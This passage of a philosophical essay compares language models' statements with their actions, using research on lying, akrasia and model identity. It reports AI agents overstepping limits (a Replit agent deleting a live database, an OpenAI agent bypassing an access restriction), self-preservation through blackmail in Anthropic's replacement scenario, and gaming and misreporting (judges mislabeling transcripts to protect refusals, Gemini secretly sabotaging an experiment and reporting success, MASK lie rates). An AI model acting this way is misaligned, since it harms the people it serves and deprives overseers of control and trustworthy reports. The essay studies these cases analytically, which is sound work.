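In some experiments, the model does write down the relevant fact just before it acts. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had models play a game with colored buttons. Each button pays a random reward around its own average, and the player tries to earn as much as possible in 50 turns. A player who keeps pressing the best button found so far may never discover a better one. A standard method for avoiding this, UCB (upper confidence bound), scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that is larger for buttons the player has rarely tried. The player then presses the button with the highest score.

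The researchers told Gemma2 27B to write out this method, calculate the scores and then act on them. The model correctly identified the button with the highest score in 87 percent of its responses. In those responses, it pressed that button only 21 percent of the time, and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58 percent of the time (64 percent according to the paper's introduction). The calculation and the action were part of the same response, so the instance that acted had the right answer in its context. In this respect the experiment is better evidence than the wall reports from the maze, which came from separate runs.

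The model could sometimes act on what it knew. When Schmied and colleagues made sure that every button had been tried at the start, Gemma2 27B did almost as well as the UCB method, so its trouble was mainly with untried options. A diner who agrees that she should try somewhere new and then books her usual restaurant would be a closer match than Ben, because she needn't have forgotten anything.

The smallest model, Gemma2 2B, showed something more like a habit. When one button had been pressed many times earlier in the game, the model nearly always pressed it again, regardless of the reward. The 27B model mostly avoided this. The researchers suspect that the tendency comes from pretraining, in which a network learns to continue patterns in text. After they trained the 2B model further by rewarding it for good results, it chose the most frequent button about half as often after short runs of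 repetition, but still too often after long ones. These models are old and fairly small, and the researchers call for tests of stronger ones.

### Measuring the gap in a maze

Okcu and colleagues tried to measure how much worse a model performs because it fails to use information it has. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. At every step it received the whole map and was told whether it had the key, but it got no record of its earlier moves. The researchers analyzed 3,194 decisions from 200 attempts.

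For each decision, they had to estimate the model's beliefs and its preferences. To estimate its beliefs, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to work out from the network's internal activity where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The probes gave a probability for each possible state of the maze. To estimate its preferences, they looked for the values that best explained its moves, assuming that it tends to choose moves leading to states it values more.

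Let g(s, a) be the estimated value of the state that action a leads to from state s, and let E be the average over possible states, weighted by their probabilities. If the model takes action a, then

R = max E[g(s, a′)] − E[g(s, a)]

I = E[max g(s, a′)] − max E[g(s, a′)]

where each maximum is over the available actions a′. R is the belief–action gap, the value that the model loses compared with the best action given its estimated belief. I is the value of perfect information, or how much more the model could expect to gain if it knew the true state before choosing. R and I add up to the total expected loss.

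Suppose there are two states and two moves. The right move in each state is worth 1, and the wrong one is worth 0.

| | Probability | Value of going left | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| State 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected value | | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If the agent goes right, R is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An agent that knew the state could always get 1, so I is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the total loss is 0.8. If the agent goes left, R is 0 and I is still 0.2. The agent might turn out to be in state 2, but it has made the best use of its belief. Ben's loss on the way to work is almost all R, because knowing more about the bridge wouldn't have helped him.

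Okcu and colleagues compared the moves the model made when forced to answer at once with those it made after reasoning.

| | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Reasoning cut the gap between the model's belief and its actions by over 40 percent, although the probes recovered the maze less precisely. The model's moves apparently fitted its belief better without that belief becoming clearer.

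### How good is the measure?

The estimates behind these numbers are weak. The probes identified the agent's exact location 34.8 percent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 percent afterwards, on states they hadn't seen in training. Their best guess was usually within one cell before reasoning, but an error of one cell can mistake a wall for an open path. If a probe gets the location wrong, the model may score lower on R for ignoring a belief it never had. Location errors can't explain the whole drop in R, though, because R also fell, from 0.514 to 0.288, in decisions where every probe was right both before and after reasoning.

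The estimate of the model's preferences is a bigger problem. It correctly predicted only 29.2 percent of new moves before reasoning and 45.2 percent after. Random guessing among the four directions would get 25 percent right. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so the same R may not mean quite the same thing in both. The fall in R is therefore suggestive, but its exact size means little.

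The three cases in which the model moved into a wall it could report don't depend on either estimate. They come from 13 decisions, mostly failures, that the researchers chose for close study, so they show that this can happen but not how often. In 33 states that the researchers used to study its failures, the model answered 93.9 percent of questions about neighboring walls correctly.

For some decisions, Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points. Each time, they made it choose a move and separately asked it six questions about its surroundings, such as whether there was a wall to its left. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but an answer went from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in only 14 of those cases. The model switched from a good move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases it answered all six questions correctly before and after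 the switch.

Those 66 cases may not be like Ben's, even though the model's answers about the facts stayed accurate as its choice got worse. The six questions covered only the neighboring cells, the key and the door, and someone can know where the nearest walls are and still be mistaken about the way to the goal. The three wall cases remain the clearest examples in the study, because whether a move hits a wall depends only on the neighboring cell.

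### Playing badly against a predictable opponent

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for the same problem in games. In the simplest one, the model and an opponent each choose A or B at the same time, over several rounds. The opponent chooses at random but with fixed probabilities, which the model can estimate from earlier rounds. Suppose the opponent plays A 70 percent of the time. Playing A earns the model 3 points against A and 9 against B, for an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.8 points. Playing B earns it 8 points against A and 2 against B, for an average of 6.2. A model that has detected the opponent's tendency to play A should therefore play B.

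The researchers used probes to estimate what Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b expected of the opponent. In about 95 percent of games, a player who always chose the better action according to that estimate would have earned more than the models did. Llama achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over choosing at random.

The 95 percent figure makes the models look worse than they were, because it counts any loss, however small. Even a model that chose the better action 95 percent of the time would do slightly worse on average than a player who always chose it. But chance variation isn't the whole explanation, because the researchers got the same overall result when they replaced each model's mixture of choices with its most likely choice.

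Another doubt is that the probes may have picked up a tally of past moves that the model hadn't turned into an expectation. The researchers trained the probes to find the opponent's true strategy, but a simple predictor that used only the raw history of the game did nearly as well. However, the models also earned less than they could have by acting on the estimates they gave when asked, and that comparison didn't use probes.

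The problem was partly a bias toward the letter A. When A was the better action, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was better, it gave B a much lower probability. The bias toward A remained when the researchers listed B first. This is closer to capture, in which a familiar response takes over regardless of the facts, than to a false belief about the opponent.

More capable models did better. GPT-5.4 mini could have earned more by acting on its own stated estimate in only 8.5 percent of games with two actions, but in 28.1 percent of games with three. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and a third action means more arithmetic. This suggests that the problem may be difficulty with the calculation rather than absent-mindedness. Ben has nothing to work out once he remembers the bridge, but a player may know her opponent's habits and still be unable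 to work out in her head how to respond.

### Instructions that get lost and instructions that don't work

An agent on a long task may receive an instruction at the start and break it hours later. This can happen by oversight in two ways. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the software around it may drop or summarize older parts of the conversation. If the instruction is lost this way, the instance that breaks it doesn't have it, like a night nurse who never got the day shift's note. If the instruction is still in the context and the model could repeat it, the failure is more like goal neglect.

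*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a small failure of the second kind. If a user tells a model not to say a certain word and then asks a question to which that word is the obvious answer, the model often says it anyway. When the model studied, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, obeyed, the instruction made the forbidden word less likely. When the model disobeyed, the instruction had much less effect or none, and sometimes made the word more likely, apparently by mentioning it. People's reluctance to drink from a cup linked to the label "not sodium cyanide" may have a similar cause.

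This result comes from a single small model, and a forbidden word is a special case because the instruction itself primes the model to produce it. Duncan's work suggests a more general test. A researcher could give an agent one important rule, such as never to delete a file without asking, and then add more and more unrelated rules. If the agent could still state the important rule but broke it more often as the others were added, its behavior would closely resemble goal neglect.

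When a model fails outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell what went wrong. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his project's live database. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, and Lemkin said he had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes without permission. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked". It also told him, wrongly, that the data couldn't be restored.

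The agent's remark about panic is almost no evidence of what caused the deletion. The agent wrote it afterwards, in answer to questions from an unhappy user, and a person in that position might mention panic. Like a model's explanation for rejecting a job applicant, the remark may be only a plausible story.

Better evidence would be the exact text that the model received just before it issued the command. If the freeze instruction was missing from that text, the software had lost it, and the remedy would be to keep important rules permanently in the context. If the instruction was there, we still wouldn't know that the agent had overlooked it. The agent might have misjudged what the command would do, or broken the rule knowingly. Repeating the instruction more prominently might help, but it would be safer to deny the agent permission to delete live data.

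### Does a reminder fix it?

If reminded, Ben would take the right road. No experiment described here tests whether reminding a model of a neglected fact at the moment of choice leads it to act correctly, but a few come close.

Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the model's unfinished reasoning, stating that its second-choice move was correct. When the model was less than 70 percent confident in the move it eventually made, the sentence always changed its choice. Even above 95 percent confidence, it did so in 62.5 percent of cases, while a neutral sentence changed the choice only 9.6 percent of the time. A sentence at the right point can therefore strongly affect what the model does, but this one told the model what to do, whether or not the advice was good. It could have worked without reminding the model of anything it knew, just as a passenger who said "turn left here" could get Ben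 to the other road without reminding him of anything.

Sobotka and colleagues tried something closer to a reminder by putting the model's estimated belief about the opponent into its prompt. This changed the models' choices and partly corrected their preference for the letter A, but it didn't reliably improve their scores. That counts against a simple comparison with Ben, who only needs to be reminded of the fact. Perhaps the models still couldn't do the calculation. Reasoning models, which can write the calculation out, mostly lost the preference for a letter, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often stated its belief about the opponent while reasoning. A chain of thought may therefore work partly as a reminder that the model gives itself.

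A proper test would add only the neglected fact to the prompt. For the maze, the researcher could add "There is a wall to the left" to one prompt and, for comparison, an equally true sentence about an irrelevant wall to another. For the riddle, the added sentence could be "Note that he leaves on Monday." If the model then chose correctly, it would resemble Ben. If it agreed that the cowboy left on Monday and still answered that Friday was his horse, it would be more like the visitor who trembles on the glass walkway while agreeing that it is safe.

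The altered riddles are currently the best match for a capture error, because the models did worse on the riddles whose originals they knew best. This result comes from models answering without extended reasoning. The match with Ben will remain less certain until somebody tries the reminder.

Ben also makes the same mistake the next morning, although he remembers the first one. The maze experiment can't show whether a model would do this. After walking into a wall, the agent received the same map again with no record of the failed move, so if it tried the wall a second time, it wasn't ignoring its earlier failure. To test this, the researchers could add a line saying that the last attempt to go left had failed. If the agent kept going left despite that line, its mistake would be harder to excuse than Ben's, because Ben has a day in which to forget.

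We should expect the error to return in new conversations, because correcting a model about the cowboy doesn't change its weights. Ben's habit of taking his old route will fade after enough mornings on the detour. The equivalent for a model is further training, which made Gemma2 2B less likely to press a button just because it had pressed that button before.

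## Is the model's statement sincere, or is the gap a lie?

Comparing a language model to people with implicit bias, alief or absent-mindedness assumes that the model means what it says, and it may not. Suppose Juliet thought her black students less intelligent and argued for equality only because her university expected it. Her grading would still contradict her words, but she would be lying, and we wouldn't need alief or in-between believing to explain the contradiction.

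### What sincerity requires

According to *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025), a sincere speaker who asserts something typically intends to express a belief. A liar says something she believes to be false and intends her audience to accept it. Many statements are neither sincere nor lies. An actor who announces on stage that the castle is burning isn't expressing a belief or trying to fool anyone, and a child who recites a pledge may have no view about what it means.

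Sincerity can't require full belief, or Juliet would become insincere as soon as we decided that she only partly believes in equality. It seems enough that she is trying to say what she thinks. We judge this from other things she does. For instance, she gives her friends the same opinion she gives her dean, and she would stand by it even if she lost something by it.

An experimenter can look for similar signs in a model by asking about the same matter in several neutral ways, in separate conversations. If the answers agree, the statement doesn't depend on one wording. But a model could repeat a slogan just as consistently, so agreement doesn't show that the model uses what it states.

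A researcher can also compare the statement with the network's internal activity. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Probes of the network's activity identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 percent. If that model could talk and called a square empty when the probe indicated a black piece, we would have some reason to doubt its word. A probe for belief in racial equality would be much harder to build, because researchers would have nothing like the board to check it against.

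Finally, the experimenter can remove any incentive for the model to mislead, or give it a stronger incentive to tell the truth. This is probably the most useful of these checks, but developers reward certain answers in post-training, and the effect of those rewards stays in the weights when she takes the incentive out of the prompt.

### Five explanations of the same gap

An agent might promise a client not to share her confidential files and then send them to a competitor. The table gives five explanations for this, with an observation that would favor each.

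| Explanation | What would be going on | What would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | The model plans to send the files and makes the promise to mislead the client | It makes the promise when the client could stop it, but not when a false promise would gain nothing |
| Role-play | The model writes what a certain character would say and do | With the same facts and goals but a different character, it keeps the promise |
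| Trained formula | Post-training taught the model to produce the promise whenever confidentiality comes up | It repeats the promise where it makes no sense, and can't apply it to an unusual case |
| Akrasia | The model judges that it shouldn't send the files, all things considered, and sends them anyway | It reaches that conclusion just before acting, and doesn't revise it |
| Divided dispositions | The model treats confidentiality as binding in some situations and not in others | The split follows the situation, and survives changes of incentive and character |

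Philosophers use "akrasia" to mean acting against one's own judgment about what is best. A smoker is akratic if she concludes that, all things considered, she shouldn't have another cigarette, and then lights one. Unlike Ben, who forgets the bridge, she hasn't forgotten her conclusion. A smoker who calls cigarettes unhealthy but decides the pleasure is worth it isn't akratic, because she is doing what she thinks best.

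These explanations can overlap. A model might play a character who lies, and a trained formula might be why its dispositions are divided. But a model with divided dispositions would sometimes act on its promise of confidentiality, perhaps by removing clients' names from its reports, whereas a formula affects only what the model says about confidentiality.

### How MASK counts lies

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Each of its 1,500 examples combines a factual proposition, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent (it was 11.4 percent), with a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to say something false. For instance, an experimenter might tell the model to write publicity for a politician who wants poverty to look lower.

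The researchers separately ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms. If the answer is yes or no, they add two indirect questions about related details. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. They then use another language model to identify what the first one claimed under pressure, and they count the claim as a lie if it differs from that belief. They don't count a lie if the neutral answers disagree with one another, which they record as "no belief", or if the model avoids the question under pressure, which they record as an evasion.

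A model's honesty is separate from its accuracy, which here means whether its beliefs are true. A model that believes a falsehood and repeats it under pressure is inaccurate but honest. It is dishonest if it believes the right figure and gives a wrong one, even though its belief is accurate.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. The table gives the results for four of them as percentages. In the remaining cases, the model evaded the question or had no consistent belief.

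| Model | Lied | Told the truth | Lied at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0 | 14.2 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5 | 21.8 | 63.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6 | 47.6 | 42.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1 | 13.9 | 35.8 |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied least of these, but it also rarely told the truth. Its neutral answers were right only 23 percent of the time. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power gave correct neutral answers more often but also lied more, with a correlation of −0.60 between computing power and honesty. This is partly because larger models more often have a consistent belief to contradict. When the researchers left out examples in which a model had no belief, the correlation was weaker, and on the ten-try measure it disappeared.

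The rates don't measure how often these models lie in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts likely to elicit lies. The rates also leave out some deception, because the team counts a lie of omission as an evasion, according to *The MASK Benchmark*, its announcement on the forum LessWrong. All these models are now old, so the figures above shouldn't be taken as a guide to current systems. Researchers still use the benchmark to test ways of making models more honest, as in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025).

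### Did the model intend to mislead?

Ren and colleagues' definition of a lie requires an intention to make somebody believe the false statement, but they didn't check for this intention. Instead, they wrote the prompts so that a false answer could plausibly deceive a user or some other audience, and left out silly or obviously fictional prompts.

That makes play-acting less likely, but doesn't exclude it. A model that writes false publicity may be following an instruction to write as a spokesperson would. When Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest, the honesty scores of two Llama 2 models rose by about 9 and 12 percent, so at least some of the lies depended on what the models took their task to be. To test for intent, an experimenter could keep the spokesperson and the false claim but change the audience from voters to a drama class that knows the real figure. If the model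 made the claim equally often to both, we wouldn't need an intention to deceive to explain it.

Ren and colleagues offer other evidence that these are lies. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, they tried to release it from its role and asked about its previous answer. Its reports of having lied or told the truth agreed with their labels 83.6 percent of the time. This supports the labels, but GPT-4o may not have recognized a falsehood until it was asked, just as someone rereading her own careless email can spot a false sentence she missed while writing it.

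### A lie or a divided belief?

MASK usually doesn't classify a model as lying if its answers to neutral prompts vary. But the "no belief" category covers both a model that has never learned the fact and one that reliably says yes to one wording of the question and no to another. The second might be an in-between case of belief* in Schwitzgebel's sense, and the benchmark can't distinguish it from the first.

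Some models with inconsistent answers will also pass the consistency check by luck. Suppose a model answers yes to a question 80 percent of the time and no 20 percent of the time, whatever the prompt. It has about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of saying yes five times in a row. The researchers would then credit it with a belief, and its answer under pressure would contradict that belief one time in five. They would therefore count lies in about 7 percent of all such examples, even though the pressure had no effect. The ten-try measure is more prone to this error, because a model that has passed the check would have an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of saying no at least once in ten further tries. Ren and colleagues could correct for this by asking one more neutral question in place of the pressure prompt and measuring how often the model still contradicts itself.

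A harder problem is that a model can give stable neutral answers and still have a divided belief. Juliet would pass the check, because she defends equality every time someone asks. Her dispositions are different when she grades, and five calm questions would test only the ones she shows in debate. Rowbottom thinks her degree of belief may drop when she meets a black student, and a pressure prompt may likewise put a model into a state in which it treats the false claim as true. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that claim to present new evidence, but a belief could shift for other reasons.

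We could tell a lie from a sincere statement by giving the model a task that depends on the truth while it is still under pressure to say something false. For example, a model that has to sell a car with faulty brakes might tell a buyer that the brakes work. In the same conversation, it would also have to choose a vehicle to deliver an urgent parcel for its own employer. If it avoids the car, it has kept track of the truth while telling the buyer something else, as a liar would. If it sends the car, it may have come to treat the brakes as sound, at least for now. MASK doesn't include a second task like this.

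### Changing what a false answer achieves

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested newer models by changing only the incentive. They had a model judge transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help with mass surveillance. The judge had to label each transcript "compliant" or "non-compliant". Since Claude had refused, the right label was always "non-compliant".

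In one version of the prompt, developers would use transcripts labeled "non-compliant" to discourage similar behavior in future models, so accurate labels would help train away the refusals. In a reversed version, they would discourage whatever the judge labeled "compliant". Each model judged 18 transcripts five times in each version.

| Judge | Wrong labels when accuracy would discourage refusals | Wrong labels when the consequence was reversed |
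|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

The judges sometimes acknowledged the right label in their reasoning and then gave the wrong one. In one case, Mythos Preview wrote that "a literal answer would be NON-COMPLIANT" and then objected to how the developers would use that label. This is much closer to a lie than most of the MASK results, because the model had stated the truth and the error mostly went away when it no longer served a purpose. If the model's understanding of refusals had been stably divided, it would have given the same labels in both versions.

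However, the original instructions left room for an honest misreading. Some judges argued that a refusal complied with Anthropic's guidelines, even though it didn't comply with the operator. When Lynch and colleagues defined "non-compliant" strictly, Mythos Preview's errors fell to 6.7 percent, and it declined to give a proper label in most of the other cases. When they instead kept the looser definition but let judges officially decline, Claude judges gave the wrong label between 4.4 and 26.7 percent of the time, and at most 3.3 percent when the researchers reversed the consequence. So a minority of the wrong labels remained even when judges could openly decline. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave far fewer wrong labels from the start, but this isn't a fair ranking because the transcripts concerned values that Claude models are especially likely to defend.

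Concealment is another sign of lying. In a second simulation, models worked on an AI experiment that raised ethical objections. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with it in 11 of 20 runs. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, it reasoned that open resistance would fail, reported a routine success, and admitted what it had done only when asked directly. Several other models also interfered without permission but told the team, so their statements about their conduct were true even though the conduct conflicted with their instructions.

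### Calling an act wrong and doing it

In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment*, models wrote in their reasoning that an action was wrong and then took it. The researchers gave 16 models control of email at a fictional company. In the main scenario, each model had the goal of serving American interests. It then read that an executive named Kyle was taking the company in another direction and would replace the model that afternoon. It also read that Kyle was having an affair. The researchers blocked the honest ways of stopping him by implying, for example, that colleagues had already failed to change his mind.

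Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80, and GPT-4o in 15. None of the models blackmailed him when there was no threat of replacement and no conflict of goals. Grok 3 Beta called using the affair "risky and unethical", then added that it might be the most effective way to get a delay. In a related scenario, DeepSeek-R1 listed a breach of confidentiality among the risks of leaking documents but decided that national security outweighed it.

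The models that called the act wrong and did it anyway mentioned an ethical objection, then judged that something else mattered more. This makes them more like a smoker who decides that the pleasure is worth it than like an akratic person, who acts against her final judgment. In another of Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 4 leaked documents in 57 percent of runs when its goal was to serve American interests, but in only 2 percent when its goal was to let ethical principles guide every decision. This fits the same reading, since its conduct seems to have followed whichever priority the instructions gave it.

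Clear evidence of akrasia would be a model that ends its deliberation with "all things considered, I should not send this" and then sends it. Gemma2 27B came closer when it worked out which colored button its method recommended and then pressed a different one. But the experimenters had given it that method, and nothing obvious tempted it to depart from it. We would also have to trust that the written reasoning records how the model reached its decision. If it doesn't, the model might write "unethical" because words like that usually appear in discussions of blackmail.

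The models hadn't overlooked the ethical problem either, since they raised it themselves. Adding direct rules, including one against using personal affairs as leverage, cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent and its rate of leaking documents from 96 to 75 percent. If the models had only forgotten the rules, a reminder should have lowered both rates further.

### Was it all a performance?

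Anthropic gave the model in its study a character's name, Alex, and a plot with an affair and a deadline. It acknowledges that the prompts may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses a detail because a story wouldn't include it without a reason. To check whether models treated the scenario as fiction, the researchers had Claude Opus 4 first consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It called the situation a test in 64.8 percent of 500 runs and real in 21.4 percent. It blackmailed in 6.5 percent of the runs it called a test and 55.1 percent of those it called real.

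The model blackmailed Kyle more often when it said the situation was real. If it had blackmailed him because it knew he was fictional, we would expect the opposite. This is some evidence against the simplest role-play explanation, but it doesn't rule out a subtler one, in which the model was writing Alex's thoughts and called the situation real because it is real for Alex. The researchers also didn't control when the model called the situation real, so whatever led it to say so may also have led it to blackmail. They could learn more by replacing Alex with a character known for integrity, while leaving the goal and the threat unchanged.

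No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this scenario, according to a 2026 Anthropic post quoted by the blogger skybrian in *Teaching Claude why*. A perfect score on a familiar test could mean that the models learned only how to behave in this test. One reason to take this possibility seriously is that, according to Anthropic's original post, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, training on prompts very similar to the test greatly reduced blackmail but didn't improve behavior on a separate assessment. Demonstrations of good behavior were often insufficient too, and the best methods included teaching the model to explain its reasons.

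The same comparison would help with a model's statements. If a model has learned to reject blackmail only when the word comes up, it should do badly when a prompt describes such a threat without naming it, or asks for advice to a friend who is about to make one. If it applies the principle in all these cases, "trained formula" is no longer a good description, even though the principle came from training. Juliet learned her views from books and teachers, and nobody thinks them insincere for that.

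### An agent that posted its results in public

All of these experiments used invented situations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model the company's own staff were using for long tasks took unwanted actions that earlier tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

*OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, a commentary on the report, quotes one example. Staff had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The project's instructions called for a public post, and the model followed those instead, getting around a restriction on outside access to do so.

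Lying doesn't explain this well, because a public post is a poor way to hide anything, and the quoted passage mentions no promise that the model broke. There is also no sign that it thought the post was wrong. It had two conflicting instructions and acted on one. Forgetting may have contributed, as it does in other oversight failures by agents. *generichousewife b's shortform* quotes OpenAI as finding that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped. To tell forgetting from disregard, we would need to know whether the model could still state the Slack rule when it posted. If it could, its persistence in getting past the restriction would be harder to call an oversight.

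### Do models assert anything at all?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that a model's statement is neither sincere nor a lie, because in their view a model's output has no literal meaning. They begin with sentences that have several readings, such as "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." When a person says this, her intention determines who was wearing whose glasses, so if a language model has no such intention, nothing determines which reading is correct. They extend the argument to every sentence, arguing that marks on a page mean nothing by themselves. For example, the word "boot" can refer to footwear or to part of a car, depending on which convention the speaker intends to follow.

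Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, reaches the related conclusion that a simple chatbot has no communicative intent or, properly speaking, beliefs. He compares the chatbot with a man named Bob. Both tell Alice that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Bob knows Alice is listening and wants to inform her, and he could check a map or argue with someone who disagreed. The chatbot produces a likely continuation of the text. Shanahan allows that more complex systems might one day deserve to be described as having intent and beliefs.

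If these philosophers are right, a model's claim to treat everyone equally isn't an avowal, and Juliet has no counterpart among language models. The mismatch would still matter to a job applicant, but it would be more like a mismatch between a brochure and a product.

One reply is that a model can borrow meaning from the people whose language it uses. We can refer to Aristotle without having met him because we defer to a community that already uses the name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that deference explains only unusual cases of ambiguity. Someone who repeats an overheard remark about a bat may not know whether it was about an animal or sports equipment, but someone who says for herself that a bat is stuck in the window normally means one or the other.

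But a model's later behavior can favor one reading. If it writes that a bat is stuck in the window, then recommends thick gloves and calling a wildlife rescue, it is treating the bat as an animal. Whether that amounts to an intention depends on what an intention is. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal states that represent the world, because these states carry information about it and affect what the models produce. But they leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and intentions also require. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further, arguing that since models can answer questions and make suggestions, they have beliefs and desires.

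The labeling experiment also bears on this dispute, because Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same transcripts different labels depending on what the labels would lead to, and choosing words for their effect on others is a large part of what we mean by communicative intent. A skeptic can reply that the model has only learned how people write when they have such intentions. That reply was stronger against Shanahan's chatbot, which could only answer questions, than it is against an agent that can read a file, describe it and then check its description.

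## Where does the comparison between people and models break down?

Juliet defends equality at lunch and marks essays afterwards, and people who disagree about what she believes still agree that one person does both. Researchers who compare a language model's statements with its choices often can't assume that both come from a single agent. The comparison with people is also weaker because nobody has shown that a model feels anything, its statements and actions are both text, and a company has trained it to say much of what it says.

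### One Juliet, many conversations

If a model produces an egalitarian statement in one conversation and a biased grade in another, it isn't obvious that any one subject has contradicted itself.

Chalmers holds that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his definition of a thread as a series of instances, each of which receives the conversation so far from the previous one. The model itself may change within a thread, since some services send different messages to different models. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* uses Chalmers's example of an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on machines around the world, to argue that virtual entities are as real as everyday ones.

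Chalmers also compares models to the characters in the television series *Severance*, who undergo a procedure that gives them separate selves at work and at home, with no shared memories. If Juliet had undergone it, and the Juliet who grades knew nothing of the Juliet who debates, her students could still complain about their marks, but it would be odd to accuse the debater of failing to act on what she says. Chalmers leans toward the view that memory and other psychological connections make someone the same person over time, and on that view the two Juliets would be different subjects.

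Beckmann and Butlin also start from the single conversation, but look at what connects its steps inside the network. As a model processes each token, it stores vectors (lists of numbers) that it uses to process later tokens, so each step draws on earlier processing as well as earlier words. In one experiment, Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". A representation of the word "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line and influenced the wording until the line ended with "rabbit". If another model took over halfway, it would have to process the text again from the start and might end the line differently. Beckmann and Butlin therefore count two minds when the model changes, where Chalmers counts one.

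The philosopher Jonathan Birch sees no lasting subject even within one conversation, because he thinks only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step with the next, and that this is too little. The stored vectors are a good reply because they carry more than the transcript does. The reply is weaker when a conversation moves to another server, which usually has to rebuild the vectors from the transcript. But the same model reading the same text produces almost the same vectors.

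### When the character changes

A single conversation can also contain more than one character. Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" to mean a stable set of dispositions that we can recognize again and interpret as a character with values and traits. Post-training makes the helpful assistant the usual persona, but some users draw out another that claims to be conscious, which Chalmers calls Aura.

To find out what makes the Aura persona persist, Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen3 32B a conversation in which Aura had emerged. They left the text unchanged but shifted the vectors the model had stored for its own earlier words toward the assistant persona. They asked the model ten times who it was. The unaltered version called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered version called itself a "language model" every time. This was a preliminary experiment with one model, but it is fairly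 direct evidence that a persona persists partly through stored activity and not just through the text of the conversation.

There are two proposed ways of counting minds by persona. On the instance-persona view, a mind lasts as long as one persona remains active in one conversation. On the model-persona view, the same mind is present wherever a given model adopts a given persona, even across thousands of simultaneous conversations. The table shows how many minds would be behind a statement and an act on each view.

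| Where the statement and the act occur | Virtual instance | Thread | Instance-persona | Model-persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation, same model and persona | One | One | One | One |
| One conversation, but another model takes over | Two | One | Two | Two |
| One conversation, but the persona changes | One | One | Two | Two |
| Separate conversations, same model and persona | Two | Two | Two | One |

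The closest human case to a change of persona is Phineas Gage, a railroad worker whose character changed radically after an iron rod passed through his brain. His acquaintances said that he was "no longer Gage", but we usually think he was the same person before and after the accident. A supporter of the virtual instance view can likewise say that the same instance survives a change of persona, since the new persona has access to everything the model stored under the old one, just as Gage kept his memories.

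The model-persona view has the opposite difficulty, because nothing that happens in one conversation affects another. If one user convinced Aura that an event took place and another convinced it that the event didn't, a single mind would believe both. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times because of different experiences. That defense seems reasonable, but it also shows why such a contradiction wouldn't make the model like Juliet, who has the same evidence when she debates and when she grades.

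Congdon doubts that threads hold together at all. Some models send each token through a different part of the network, and he expects a reply would stay coherent even if two models took turns writing its tokens, though he hasn't tested this. Beckmann and Butlin point out that routing tokens within one model leaves the stored vectors shared, so it doesn't break the connection they care about. Two models taking turns would break it, and a coherent reply would then be a joint product, like a story two people write by adding alternate words.

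### How much depends on the reasoning so far?

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* gives some evidence of how much instances of one model differ. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about cases, such as whether a certain player was the werewolf, without asking for a probability. They collected five separate passages of reasoning for each case, then had the model continue each passage several times and give a probability. With 30 cases, this gave 750 answers per model in each of the three domains.

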